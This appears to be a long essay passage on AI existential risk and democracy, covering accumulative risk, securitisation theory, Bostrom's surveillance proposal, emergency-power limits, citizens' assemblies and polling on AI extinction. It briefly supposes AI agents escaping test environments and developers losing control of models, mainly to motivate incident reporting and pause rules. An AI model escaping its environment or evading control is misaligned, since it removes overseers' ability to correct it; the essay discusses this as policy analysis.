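The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that some present harms are part of existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer withstand a shock. In her main example, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually destroy trust and weaken institutions, so that a further crisis could cause collapse.

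Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar path, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its survival. They consider this about as plausible as an AI takeover, but a long chain of causes can easily seem more likely than it is. If each of the three steps had a one in five chance given the one before, the whole chain would have only a 0.8% chance. These figures are also guesses of the kind AlgorithmWatch distrusts.

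Applied loosely, Kasirzadeh's idea could also make almost any social problem an existential risk, and the term would then be useless for setting priorities. The idea's practical advantage is that people can see accumulative damage build up and repair some of it along the way, so learning from mistakes is more likely to work than it would against a sudden takeover. Preventing the smaller harms is also worthwhile even if they would never have led to collapse.

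People can also cooperate without settling which danger is greater. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Sunstein developed this idea in constitutional law in the 1990s. Supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached such an agreement in 1948. Similarly, one person might want limits on AI surveillance because police misuse it against minorities, and another because a future dictatorship could use it to stay in power for ever. Stix and Maas suggest similar agreements on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

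Stix and Maas think such alliances matter because officials may dismiss a divided field as a set of rival interest groups. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute in 2003 and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed an opportunity to shape policy.

Müller and Spielkamp are more pessimistic and believe that real dialogue is impossible while longtermists treat extinction as overriding everything else. But longtermists could keep that view and still support compulsory incident reports, which could reveal both a biased hiring program and an agent that has escaped its test environment. Stix and Maas themselves warn that an agreement may break down as AI changes, or may cover only a vague principle such as "responsible AI". Even with an agreement,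 a legislature with money for ten more inspectors would have to decide how many to send to frontier laboratories and how many to check the software that police and employers already use.

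## Does the fear of extinction weaken democratic control?

When a legislature divides inspectors between frontier laboratories and software used by police, it makes the choice in public, and voters can punish it for choosing badly. Some critics fear that talk of extinction will take such choices away from legislatures by giving a few experts too much influence or persuading governments that normal procedure is too slow.

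### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, made this case from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. They call research on global catastrophes vital but object to how the field's founders approached it. Their argument, which Cremer and Kemp (2024) reprinted in an anthology, has five premises:

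1. The founding approach, which they call "techno-utopian", joins total utilitarianism and strong longtermism to transhumanism, the view that people should explore ways of living beyond present human biology.
2. Few people hold all three views.
3. Scholars have built them into the definition of existential risk and into judgements about which risks matter most.
4. These scholars advise governments, so a small group's values influence decisions that affect everyone.
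5. Some of the remedies they propose could cause catastrophes of their own.

Cremer and Kemp conclude that ordinary citizens should help decide which risks are worth taking.

The first premise describes Bostrom's early papers well, though Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many later authors accept only parts of the approach. The second premise is probably true, but the evidence for it is thin. One survey found that 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men. Neither survey measured how many people in the general public hold consequentialist or transhumanist views.

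The third premise is the most important. Because Bostrom's definition covers permanent stagnation, it puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Ord tries to avoid imposing that judgement by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He proposes that people first make themselves safe and then use a "Long Reflection" to decide what their potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is.

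They are right about stagnation and dystopia, where people's values differ. But they accept that most people would want to avoid extinction whatever their values. So their objection is strong against someone who opposes a permanent ban on AI because it would prevent a posthuman future, but much weaker against someone who wants to stop a machine from killing everyone.

To support the fourth premise, they point out that a report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risk, that Boris Johnson referred to Ord while prime minister of Britain, and that billionaires pay for much of the research. This shows that the scholars have access to powerful people, but not that governments follow their recommendations.

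### When the remedy is the danger

Response risk is the harm that trying to reduce a risk may cause. Climate scientists already include it in their assessments, but Cremer and Kemp think researchers who study human extinction neglect it. They describe two ways it could arise.

One risk of fearing extinction is that people build dangerous technology in order to be safe. Bostrom and Ord favour speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy called "differential technological development". Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years ahead which inventions will turn out to be protective, and ask why scholars so rarely consider a simple ban. A 1976 treaty banned military uses of weather modification, after the United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply routes. Research on such uses seems to have declined since.

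The other danger is that governments take too much power. Kemp describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders respond to a disaster by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. One study of natural disasters found that more people died where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, because those countries may differ in other ways.

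The main recent example is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain some migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Officials later used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Congress had set some of the law's surveillance powers to expire, but in 2006 it made most of those permanent. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after a federal oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

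This is good evidence that frightened legislators can pass bad laws. But the attacks killed about 3,000 people, and nobody thought they threatened humanity's survival. Governments don't need a threat of extinction to claim emergency powers, so it is hard to know how much worse they would behave if they faced one.

The two complaints are also in tension. Cremer and Kemp want governments to consider bans, but enforcing a ban can require surveillance. The amount of surveillance depends on the technology. Inspectors would have to watch a limited number of enormous data centres to stop the largest AI training runs, but they would have to watch everyone to stop something that anyone could make in a garage.

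### How an issue leaves normal politics

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of how fear changes the rules in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called the process securitisation. It has four steps:

1. Someone with authority, such as a president or a leading scientist, declares that there is a threat to survival.
2. The speaker names what might not survive. This is usually a state, but it can be a way of life or humanity as a whole.
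3. An audience that could reject the claim, such as a parliament or the public, accepts it. Until then the speaker has only made a "securitising move".
4. The government uses this acceptance to break rules that would normally bind it, for instance by censoring newspapers or detaining people without trial.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that an issue can go through all these steps whether or not the danger is real. In 1940, for example, the threat to Britain was real, and Parliament postponed the general election until the war in Europe was over. Calling a warning securitisation therefore doesn't prove that it was exaggerated, but it does give people a reason to ask which rules the government wants to suspend, and for how long.

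### Nuclear secrecy and the power to launch

American nuclear policy went through all four steps. After the Second World War, politicians argued that the country's safety depended on keeping the bomb's secrets. Congress agreed and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless officials chose to release it. Anyone who revealed it intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

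Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. Doctors working for the bomb project had injected hospital patients with plutonium, and in 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told staff not to release any document that mentioned human experiments and might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Cremer and Kemp, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, doubt that secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, helped by spies who had worked on the wartime project.

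The power to use the weapons became even more concentrated. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. The officers who receive the order verify that it is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argued that this arrangement is incompatible with democracy and violates the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war.

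The usual defence of letting a president launch nuclear weapons alone is that a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, too soon for Congress to debate. That may justify letting a president respond to an attack already under way, but not letting one person start a nuclear war, because a president who wanted to strike first would have time to ask Congress. Members of Congress have introduced bills since 2016 to require its approval for a first strike, but none has passed.

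Scarry's history needs qualifying, because presidential control of atomic weapons began partly as a way for an elected civilian to restrain the generals. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission.

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for Cremer and Kemp's fifth premise, since Americans lost some control over their government and it is doubtful that they became safer. But the speakers who brought this about mostly warned that the United States, rather than humanity, might not survive. Many people who feared the end of the world responded by marching and voting. In June 1982, a few months after Schell published *The Fate of the Earth*, up to a million people marched in New York against the arms race. That November, a nuclear weapons freeze was on the ballot in nine states, and voters in eight of them supported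 it.

### Two ways of talking about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a similar division in American discussions of AI. They counted how often certain themes appeared in 25 texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. Some texts described a *threat*, with an enemy and a need for urgent action. Others described a *risk*, which officials could manage through continuing precautions.

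A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was of the first kind. It mentioned China 696 times, and military themes made up 10.67% of the passages the researchers coded, compared with 3.34% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation made up 20.32% and military themes 1.60%. A commission on national security was bound to discuss military themes. The more useful finding is that most of the scientific groups named humanity as what was in danger, and some of them still asked for ordinary regulation and international cooperation.

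The researchers class the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war as a threat text that goes beyond normal risk management. That seems wrong. In a single 22-word sentence, its signatories asked governments to make the danger a "global priority" but did not propose suspending any rules.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that many proposed AI rules do not need securitisation. Drug companies and aircraft makers already have to report their test results. But they think a government would probably have to present AI as a security threat before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability.

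Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied which words occur close together in official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China. "Safety" tended to appear near "health" in the European texts, near "robustness" and "reliability" in the American ones, and near "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that each government fitted the new danger into its existing way of governing. If so, alarm about AI has mostly led officials to do more of what they were already doing. That is reassuring in the EU, where officials routinely certify products, but less so in China, where they also control what people may read. However, word patterns don't show how officials use their powers.

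### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Cremer and Kemp worry most about a proposal in Bostrom's 2019 article "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He imagines, for example, that anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have known in advance that this was impossible. If it had been possible, cities would not have survived for long, because among millions of people there are always a few who want to kill as many others as they can. Another black ball would let a country destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, so each country would have a reason to strike first. A third would give millions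 of people an incentive to do a little damage each, which would add up to a catastrophe.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a "black ball", a technology that will probably devastate civilisation unless the world is governed very differently. States today cannot stop every individual from committing a crime, and no authority can make the great powers cooperate. His general solution combines preventive policing, which would stop a lone bomber, with effective global governance, which would stop an arms race.

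In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers scan for suspicious behaviour, "freedom officers" check the recordings, and the police or a drone can intervene within minutes. Bostrom considers giving up technological development instead, but thinks this is hardly realistic and would require enormous sacrifices.

He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He warns that such surveillance could help a despot crush opposition and that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. In his view, the hypothesis gives people one reason in favour of these powers, which they have to weigh against opposing reasons.

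Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is too strong given these caveats. But they have good reason to treat his article as more than a thought experiment. He published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted its ideas in a TED talk and a magazine essay. In the box, he writes that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to exist "before the technology is invented".

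If a government had to build the surveillance system before anyone invented a technology that would destroy civilisation, citizens could never check whether the danger was real before giving up their privacy. Surveillance might also be more dangerous than the technology it is meant to stop. Suppose such an invention has a 5% chance of appearing this century, and total surveillance would certainly prevent it. If the surveillance had a 10% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, which Bostrom also counts as an existential catastrophe, building it would double the total risk. Both figures are invented, but nobody has better ones. Cremer and Kemp add that the military agencies and technology companies that would run such a system often create the dangers themselves.

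Frontier AI isn't yet like the homemade bomb, because training it takes thousands of specialised chips, but the resemblance could grow as training gets cheaper. Someone who dislikes Bostrom's solution therefore has a reason to support limits on the largest developers now, while officials can enforce them without watching everyone else.

### Three replies to the critics

The first reply, which Cremer and Kemp concede, is that an unpopular view can be correct. Few people accepted Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs when they published it in 1974. But other chemists could test their calculation, and no experiment can show that a posthuman future is worth having. So the reply works well for scholars' claims about what a technology might do, but badly for their claims about what future people should want.

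The second reply is that governments can justify action without longtermism. Shulman and Thornley argue that citizens would pay a good deal for their own safety. Some evidence also suggests that voters want more precaution than they are getting. A 2024 YouGov poll found that 39% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, and a 2025 essay in New Humanist reported that four in five Americans supported SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. Cremer and Kemp themselves expect voters to be more cautious than their governments. If they are right, fear of extinction and democratic control would often lead to the same policy.

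The third reply is that governments are more likely to do too little than too much. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears on *macrosecuritisation*, the attempt to treat something as a threat to all humanity. Sears found that past attempts had failed, mainly because great powers put their own security ahead of everyone's survival. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and both countries later built thousands of nuclear weapons.

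Sears's finding is a good reason to doubt that fear for humanity will produce a world government. It gives less reassurance about freedom within countries, because when the attempt to protect humanity fails, each government still tries to protect itself. The United States adopted nuclear secrecy this way, and something similar may be happening with AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as people through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

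National self-interest sometimes helps everyone, though. In 1969 Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because its research might help poorer enemies make such weapons cheaply. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme, so the treaty was only a partial success. Still, neither the treaty nor Nixon's decision required anyone to suspend democracy.

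### A national emergency and an ordinary bill

In September 2026 Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it threatened "the very future existence of the human race". He also listed recent failures in air travel, banking and email, and suggested they might be the start of a catastrophic breakdown.

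Sanders's Senate speech on artificial intelligence has the first two features of securitisation: he declared a threat to survival and named humanity as what might not survive. The third is missing because his audience, Congress, has not accepted the claim. The fourth is missing because he did not ask anyone to suspend the normal rules. In Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he says he wants to work with colleagues to pass legislation.

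The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* reported that Sanders had called on Trump to act, but the demands it quotes are addressed to Congress. The "Mr. President" in his speech was probably the senator presiding over the chamber, who is addressed by that title. The difference matters because calling AI a national emergency gives a senator no special legal powers, but a president who formally declares one gains access to more than 100.

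Sanders too used ordinary comparisons, saying that a health department would close a restaurant whose food made customers sick and that Congress would be in uproar if a toy injured children. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be "misplaced", according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Earlier in the year, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed halting the construction of AI data centres. His office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that this would "give democracy a chance to catch up". Leaders who invoke emergencies usually claim that there is no time for debate, but Sanders wanted to stop the technology to allow time for it.

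An ordinary bill can still do harm, as the Patriot Act showed, and Sanders's bill would give a new department wide powers. But companies and critics have had months to attack it, and if it passes, courts can review how the department uses those powers and a later Congress can repeal the law.

Critics can find better examples in presidents' actions. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such a rule fits easily within normal politics, but Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration later imposed conditions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases without a hearing. Britain and the United States also set up their AI safety institutes without a legislative vote, as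 New Humanist points out, though the institutes could only advise.

These cases show governments acting on AI without much democratic control, but they are weaker evidence that fear of extinction was the cause. Biden's order mostly addressed nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Trump administration's conditions were about hacking. When scientists and company heads warned that AI might destroy humanity, Trump chose a voluntary accord and promised to win the race, and did not claim emergency powers. In 2026, rivalry with China and fear of cyberattacks have been more useful to the executive than fear of extinction.

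Companies have made many of the most important decisions without any vote. Shortly before Sanders spoke, Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models because people might lose control of them, according to Common Dreams. That may have been wise, but the public would have had no more say if Anthropic had decided to continue. Sanders argued that people who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust the billionaires who own these companies.

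None of this shows how a government would behave after an AI system had killed thousands of people. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and it included some powers that the Justice Department had sought unsuccessfully before. After an AI disaster, officials would probably turn to existing proposals too. Legislators who want to protect both lives and liberties therefore have good reason to set limits on emergency powers before a disaster.

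## How could extreme risks be governed with public consent?

Legislators have little to gain by setting limits before a disaster, because they will probably face an election before it comes. Members of the US House of Representatives, for example, serve two-year terms. Officials may also be unable to explain a danger such as an engineered virus without helping someone create it. AI companies can release several models in the time Congress takes to pass one law. Many of the people at risk live abroad or are not yet born, so candidates do not need their votes.

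### Why preparation wins no votes

The best evidence on how elections affect preparation comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They compared each county's vote with federal spending there over the previous three years, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national trends, disaster damage and the party's previous vote share.

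The president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in its share of the vote where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. On average, it gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

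Voters rewarded disaster relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris. They did not reward even the projects that began and ended within one term of office. Longer terms might therefore change little, even though a flood defence may prove its worth only after the president who paid for it has left. Preventing extinction would earn politicians especially little reward, since everyone would share the benefit and nobody would receive a payment.

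The $15 is an average for past projects, so the next one might do less good. Voters may also care more about a danger already in the news, such as AI, than about a flood defence they have never heard of. But a politician who wants to prevent a catastrophe probably can't count on voters' gratitude, which is why many reformers want to give part of the job to unelected people.

### Citizens chosen by lot

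The organisers of a *citizens' assembly* choose ordinary people at random, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. The members, who do not have to seek re-election, question experts, discuss the subject for several days or months and make recommendations.

In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, a subject that politicians had avoided for years. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The 150 members of the French climate convention met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. More than 60% of these are now policy, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that favours such assemblies. But in early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its use of their work. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter",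 but he rejected some and his government weakened others.

Ordinary people can also judge technical dangers. In 1976, a year after the Asilomar meeting, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at the city's universities. City officials appointed a board of residents, not chosen at random, that included a nurse, a nun and a structural engineer. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required, and the council made those safeguards law.

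An assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend for four days. These volunteers were better educated and slightly less right-wing than the other respondents. The organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery, which partly corrected the imbalance.

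In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 81% who worried about hacking and 59% who worried about jobs. The assembly's 20 proposals included a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and help for people changing careers. Its members also wanted limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, but they did not choose extinction as one of their five main issues. A university organised the assembly, so no government was obliged to respond.

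Others want permanent or much larger assemblies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report proposing a standing assembly for Britain. An article in Fortune (2023) proposed a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI, citing the European Union's use of four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens in 2021–22. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, likewise wants a worldwide assembly independent of both governments and AI companies. Such an assembly would give people outside the United States and China a voice, but because it would be independent of governments, nobody would have to obey it.

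In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) suggests a way to give an assembly some power. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then select three "constitutions", documents setting out how a model should behave. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. This would influence companies without a new licensing law, but the council could not decide whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

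### Agreeing on warning signs

Collingridge's dilemma applies to assemblies too. One that meets early has nothing definite to judge, and one that meets late can change little. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose choosing early warning signs that would tell the public when to pay attention. The title refers to the canaries that miners took underground to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

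1. Experts list the milestones that AI would have to pass before some major event, such as matching people at economically useful tasks.
2. They draw a map showing which milestones depend on which others.
3. They pick out the milestones that would make many others possible. These are the canaries.

One proposed canary, or early warning sign, is flexible memory, the ability to store and reuse knowledge. It would probably help a system keep learning and revise old beliefs. When researchers reached a canary, citizens and officials would discuss what to do while they could still influence the outcome.

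Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype. They drew their sample map themselves, using interviews with 25 experts, and admit that such a map could be wrong or could help developers see what to work on next. Progress might also be too fast for any debate after a warning sign appears.

A warning also achieves little unless somebody has to act on it, and no law set out what should follow the Hugging Face breach. A legislature could decide this in advance. For example, it might require all training above a certain size to stop for 60 days if a model breaks out of its test environment, while legislators vote on what to do next. The public would then consent to the rule while there was time to think about it, and officials could explain it without revealing dangerous technical details.

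### Commissions and guardians of the future

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, published in October 2026, Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, proposed a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and public and private representatives, including AI developers. Its first report would be due within six months. Baird would ask the commission what the government should do, what developers owe the public, who should share information with whom, and which international agreements are most urgent. She would require safety reviews and independent evaluators inside companies without waiting for the report.

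Her main precedent is the commission set up to investigate the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose findings helped to reorganise American intelligence. An earlier commission, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned in 1999 that Americans would probably die on their own soil, "possibly in large numbers", and in early 2001 it proposed a homeland security agency. Congress created such a department only after the attacks.

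Britain regulated embryo research without a disaster to prompt it. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 it recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in laboratories. Parliament did not adopt both until 1990, six years later, and an AI commission might not have that long.

Commissions usually disband once they have reported. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, an article about New Zealand, therefore argues for a lasting body that would look ahead and coordinate the government's work on extreme risks. It should be both apolitical and accountable, which is hard to achieve because an official whom ministers cannot dismiss is free to give unwelcome advice but is also hard for voters to remove.

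Several countries have created bodies to speak for people not yet born. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members, all legislators, question the government about its long-term plans and commission studies, but rarely handle bills. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations, which those bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled it. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to know how much difference she made.

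Israel went further in 2001 by giving a commissioner the right to demand information and to request time to comment on bills, which could delay their passage. Many legislators disliked the delays, and parliament did not appoint a successor when his term ended in 2006. A commissioner for future generations needs the support of current politicians. Even one whose position was secure could only guess what future people would want, though it is fairly safe to assume that most would want to be born into a world that had not collapsed.

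### Emergency laws with an end built in

If a disaster does come, there may be no time for an assembly or a commission. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman worked out how a democracy could act quickly without giving up control for good in his article "The Emergency Constitution" (2004). His scheme has three stages:

1. The president may use emergency powers alone for a week or two, until Congress can vote.
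2. A simple majority in Congress can extend the powers for about two months.
3. Each further two months requires a larger majority: 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

Ackerman would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency.

The House votes on the Patriot Act show how these rising majorities could work. In October 2001, 84% of the members who voted supported the Act, so even the 80% rule would not have stopped it. In December 2005, only 59% of those voting supported making most of the expiring powers permanent, so those powers would have lapsed under Ackerman's rule.

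South Africa's 1996 constitution has a simpler version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days. A majority of the National Assembly can extend it once, and every later extension needs the support of 60% of members. But during COVID-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, and ministers renewed it for two years without needing those votes. An emergency law with good safeguards therefore must also stop the government from using another law that lacks them.

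For AI, such a law might let officials disconnect a data centre or search a company's offices without the usual delay. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, urges people to draft legislation now, because after the next serious incident a furious public may press legislators to simply lash out at AI companies. Permanent safety rules, such as compulsory testing, belong in ordinary law. If they needed rising majorities for renewal, just over a fifth of either house could end them after about six months, even if the danger had grown.

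### What the public has said

Some recent polls have asked directly about extinction. In mid-September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian news report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 45% and 51% in each country agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that work on stronger systems should pause. Between 31% and 40% preferred to continue because they expected great benefits.

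When asked about AI destroying humanity, 55% to 65% of respondents called it almost inevitable, a substantial risk or a moderate one. On average, 12% said it would almost certainly happen. These answers are hard to interpret because one person's "moderate" risk may be 1% and another's 30%, a problem American intelligence analysts also faced in 1951. Opinion also shifts when the question mentions foreign rivals. Among Trump's 2024 voters, 44% favoured a pause, but almost half thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

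Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Gallup asked a similar question in 2025, but its wording covered "AI safety and data security", so someone worried only about stolen medical records could have agreed.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The institute's poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. A coalition repeated the demand for public support in March 2026, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). But the October statement did not specify whether buy-in meant a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament,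 which could give different results.

Voters in the November 2026 midterms put the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy first, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. But in an NBC exit poll, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose having a data centre nearby.

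On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports. Other totals differ because some trackers include measures from earlier in the year or began before officials had finished counting. Many measures capped a site's electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts, or gave residents more say. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, about three-quarters of voters chose an outright ban, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

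These votes are little guide to what the public thinks about extinction. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), people explained their opposition to data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, noise and other harm to daily life in 15%, and higher utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, rightly warns against treating a vote about a local building site as a vote on superintelligence. Many of these voters would be satisfied with a data centre that paid for its own power and made no noise, even though it could still be used to train a dangerous model.

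### When a majority accepts the risk

Suppose Americans voted on the launch that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and 60% were in favour. If the whole population divided that way, 132 million Americans would have refused. Many of the 7.7 billion people in other countries, who had no vote, might also have refused. The Americans in favour would be about 2.5% of humanity.

People who lose a vote usually have reason to accept the result because they can try again. Opponents of embryo research lost in Parliament in 1990, but they could keep campaigning to change the law. Nobody could reverse the launch of a technology that killed everyone, so a bare majority has much less authority to approve that risk than to approve a tax or a motorway. This objection does not apply to a short delay, because the majority can vote again next year. But delay has drawbacks and dangers of its own, so it should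 expire unless legislators renew it.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes legitimacy, a more modest standard than individual consent. He defines it as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that the power is exercised rightfully. To earn it, he argues, those in charge should make rules through institutions that people already recognise, give reasons people can understand, and let them challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. For technologies that could end humanity, people would have to be able to bring that challenge before launch. But belief alone is not enough, because a company that hid its worst test results might persuade the public to accept almost anything.

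Public consent to an extreme risk could mean at least that the public has seen the evidence, that opponents have had a fair hearing, and that far more than half of voters or their representatives agree. Amendments to the US Constitution already require supermajorities of two-thirds in both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

Other countries are harder to include. Since the eradication of smallpox, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have officially kept the virus. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where every member country has a vote, recommended destroying these stocks in 1999. The two governments wanted to keep them for research, and the assembly has put off destruction ever since. Other countries have no veto, but they have some control over the risk through the World Health Organization (WHO), because a WHO committee must approve experiments with the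 live virus and WHO inspectors visit both laboratories.

An AI treaty could give other countries similar rights to see test results and inspect laboratories, along with a share of the benefits. It could also set a limit on risk that no member may exceed alone. Governments would consent on behalf of their people, which is less convincing where people cannot choose their government.

This kind of consent might be enough for a particle collider, if the risk really is tiny. It is much harder to accept for the 1% launch. Even if two-thirds of the people in every country agreed, about 2.7 billion others would face a chance of death they had refused.
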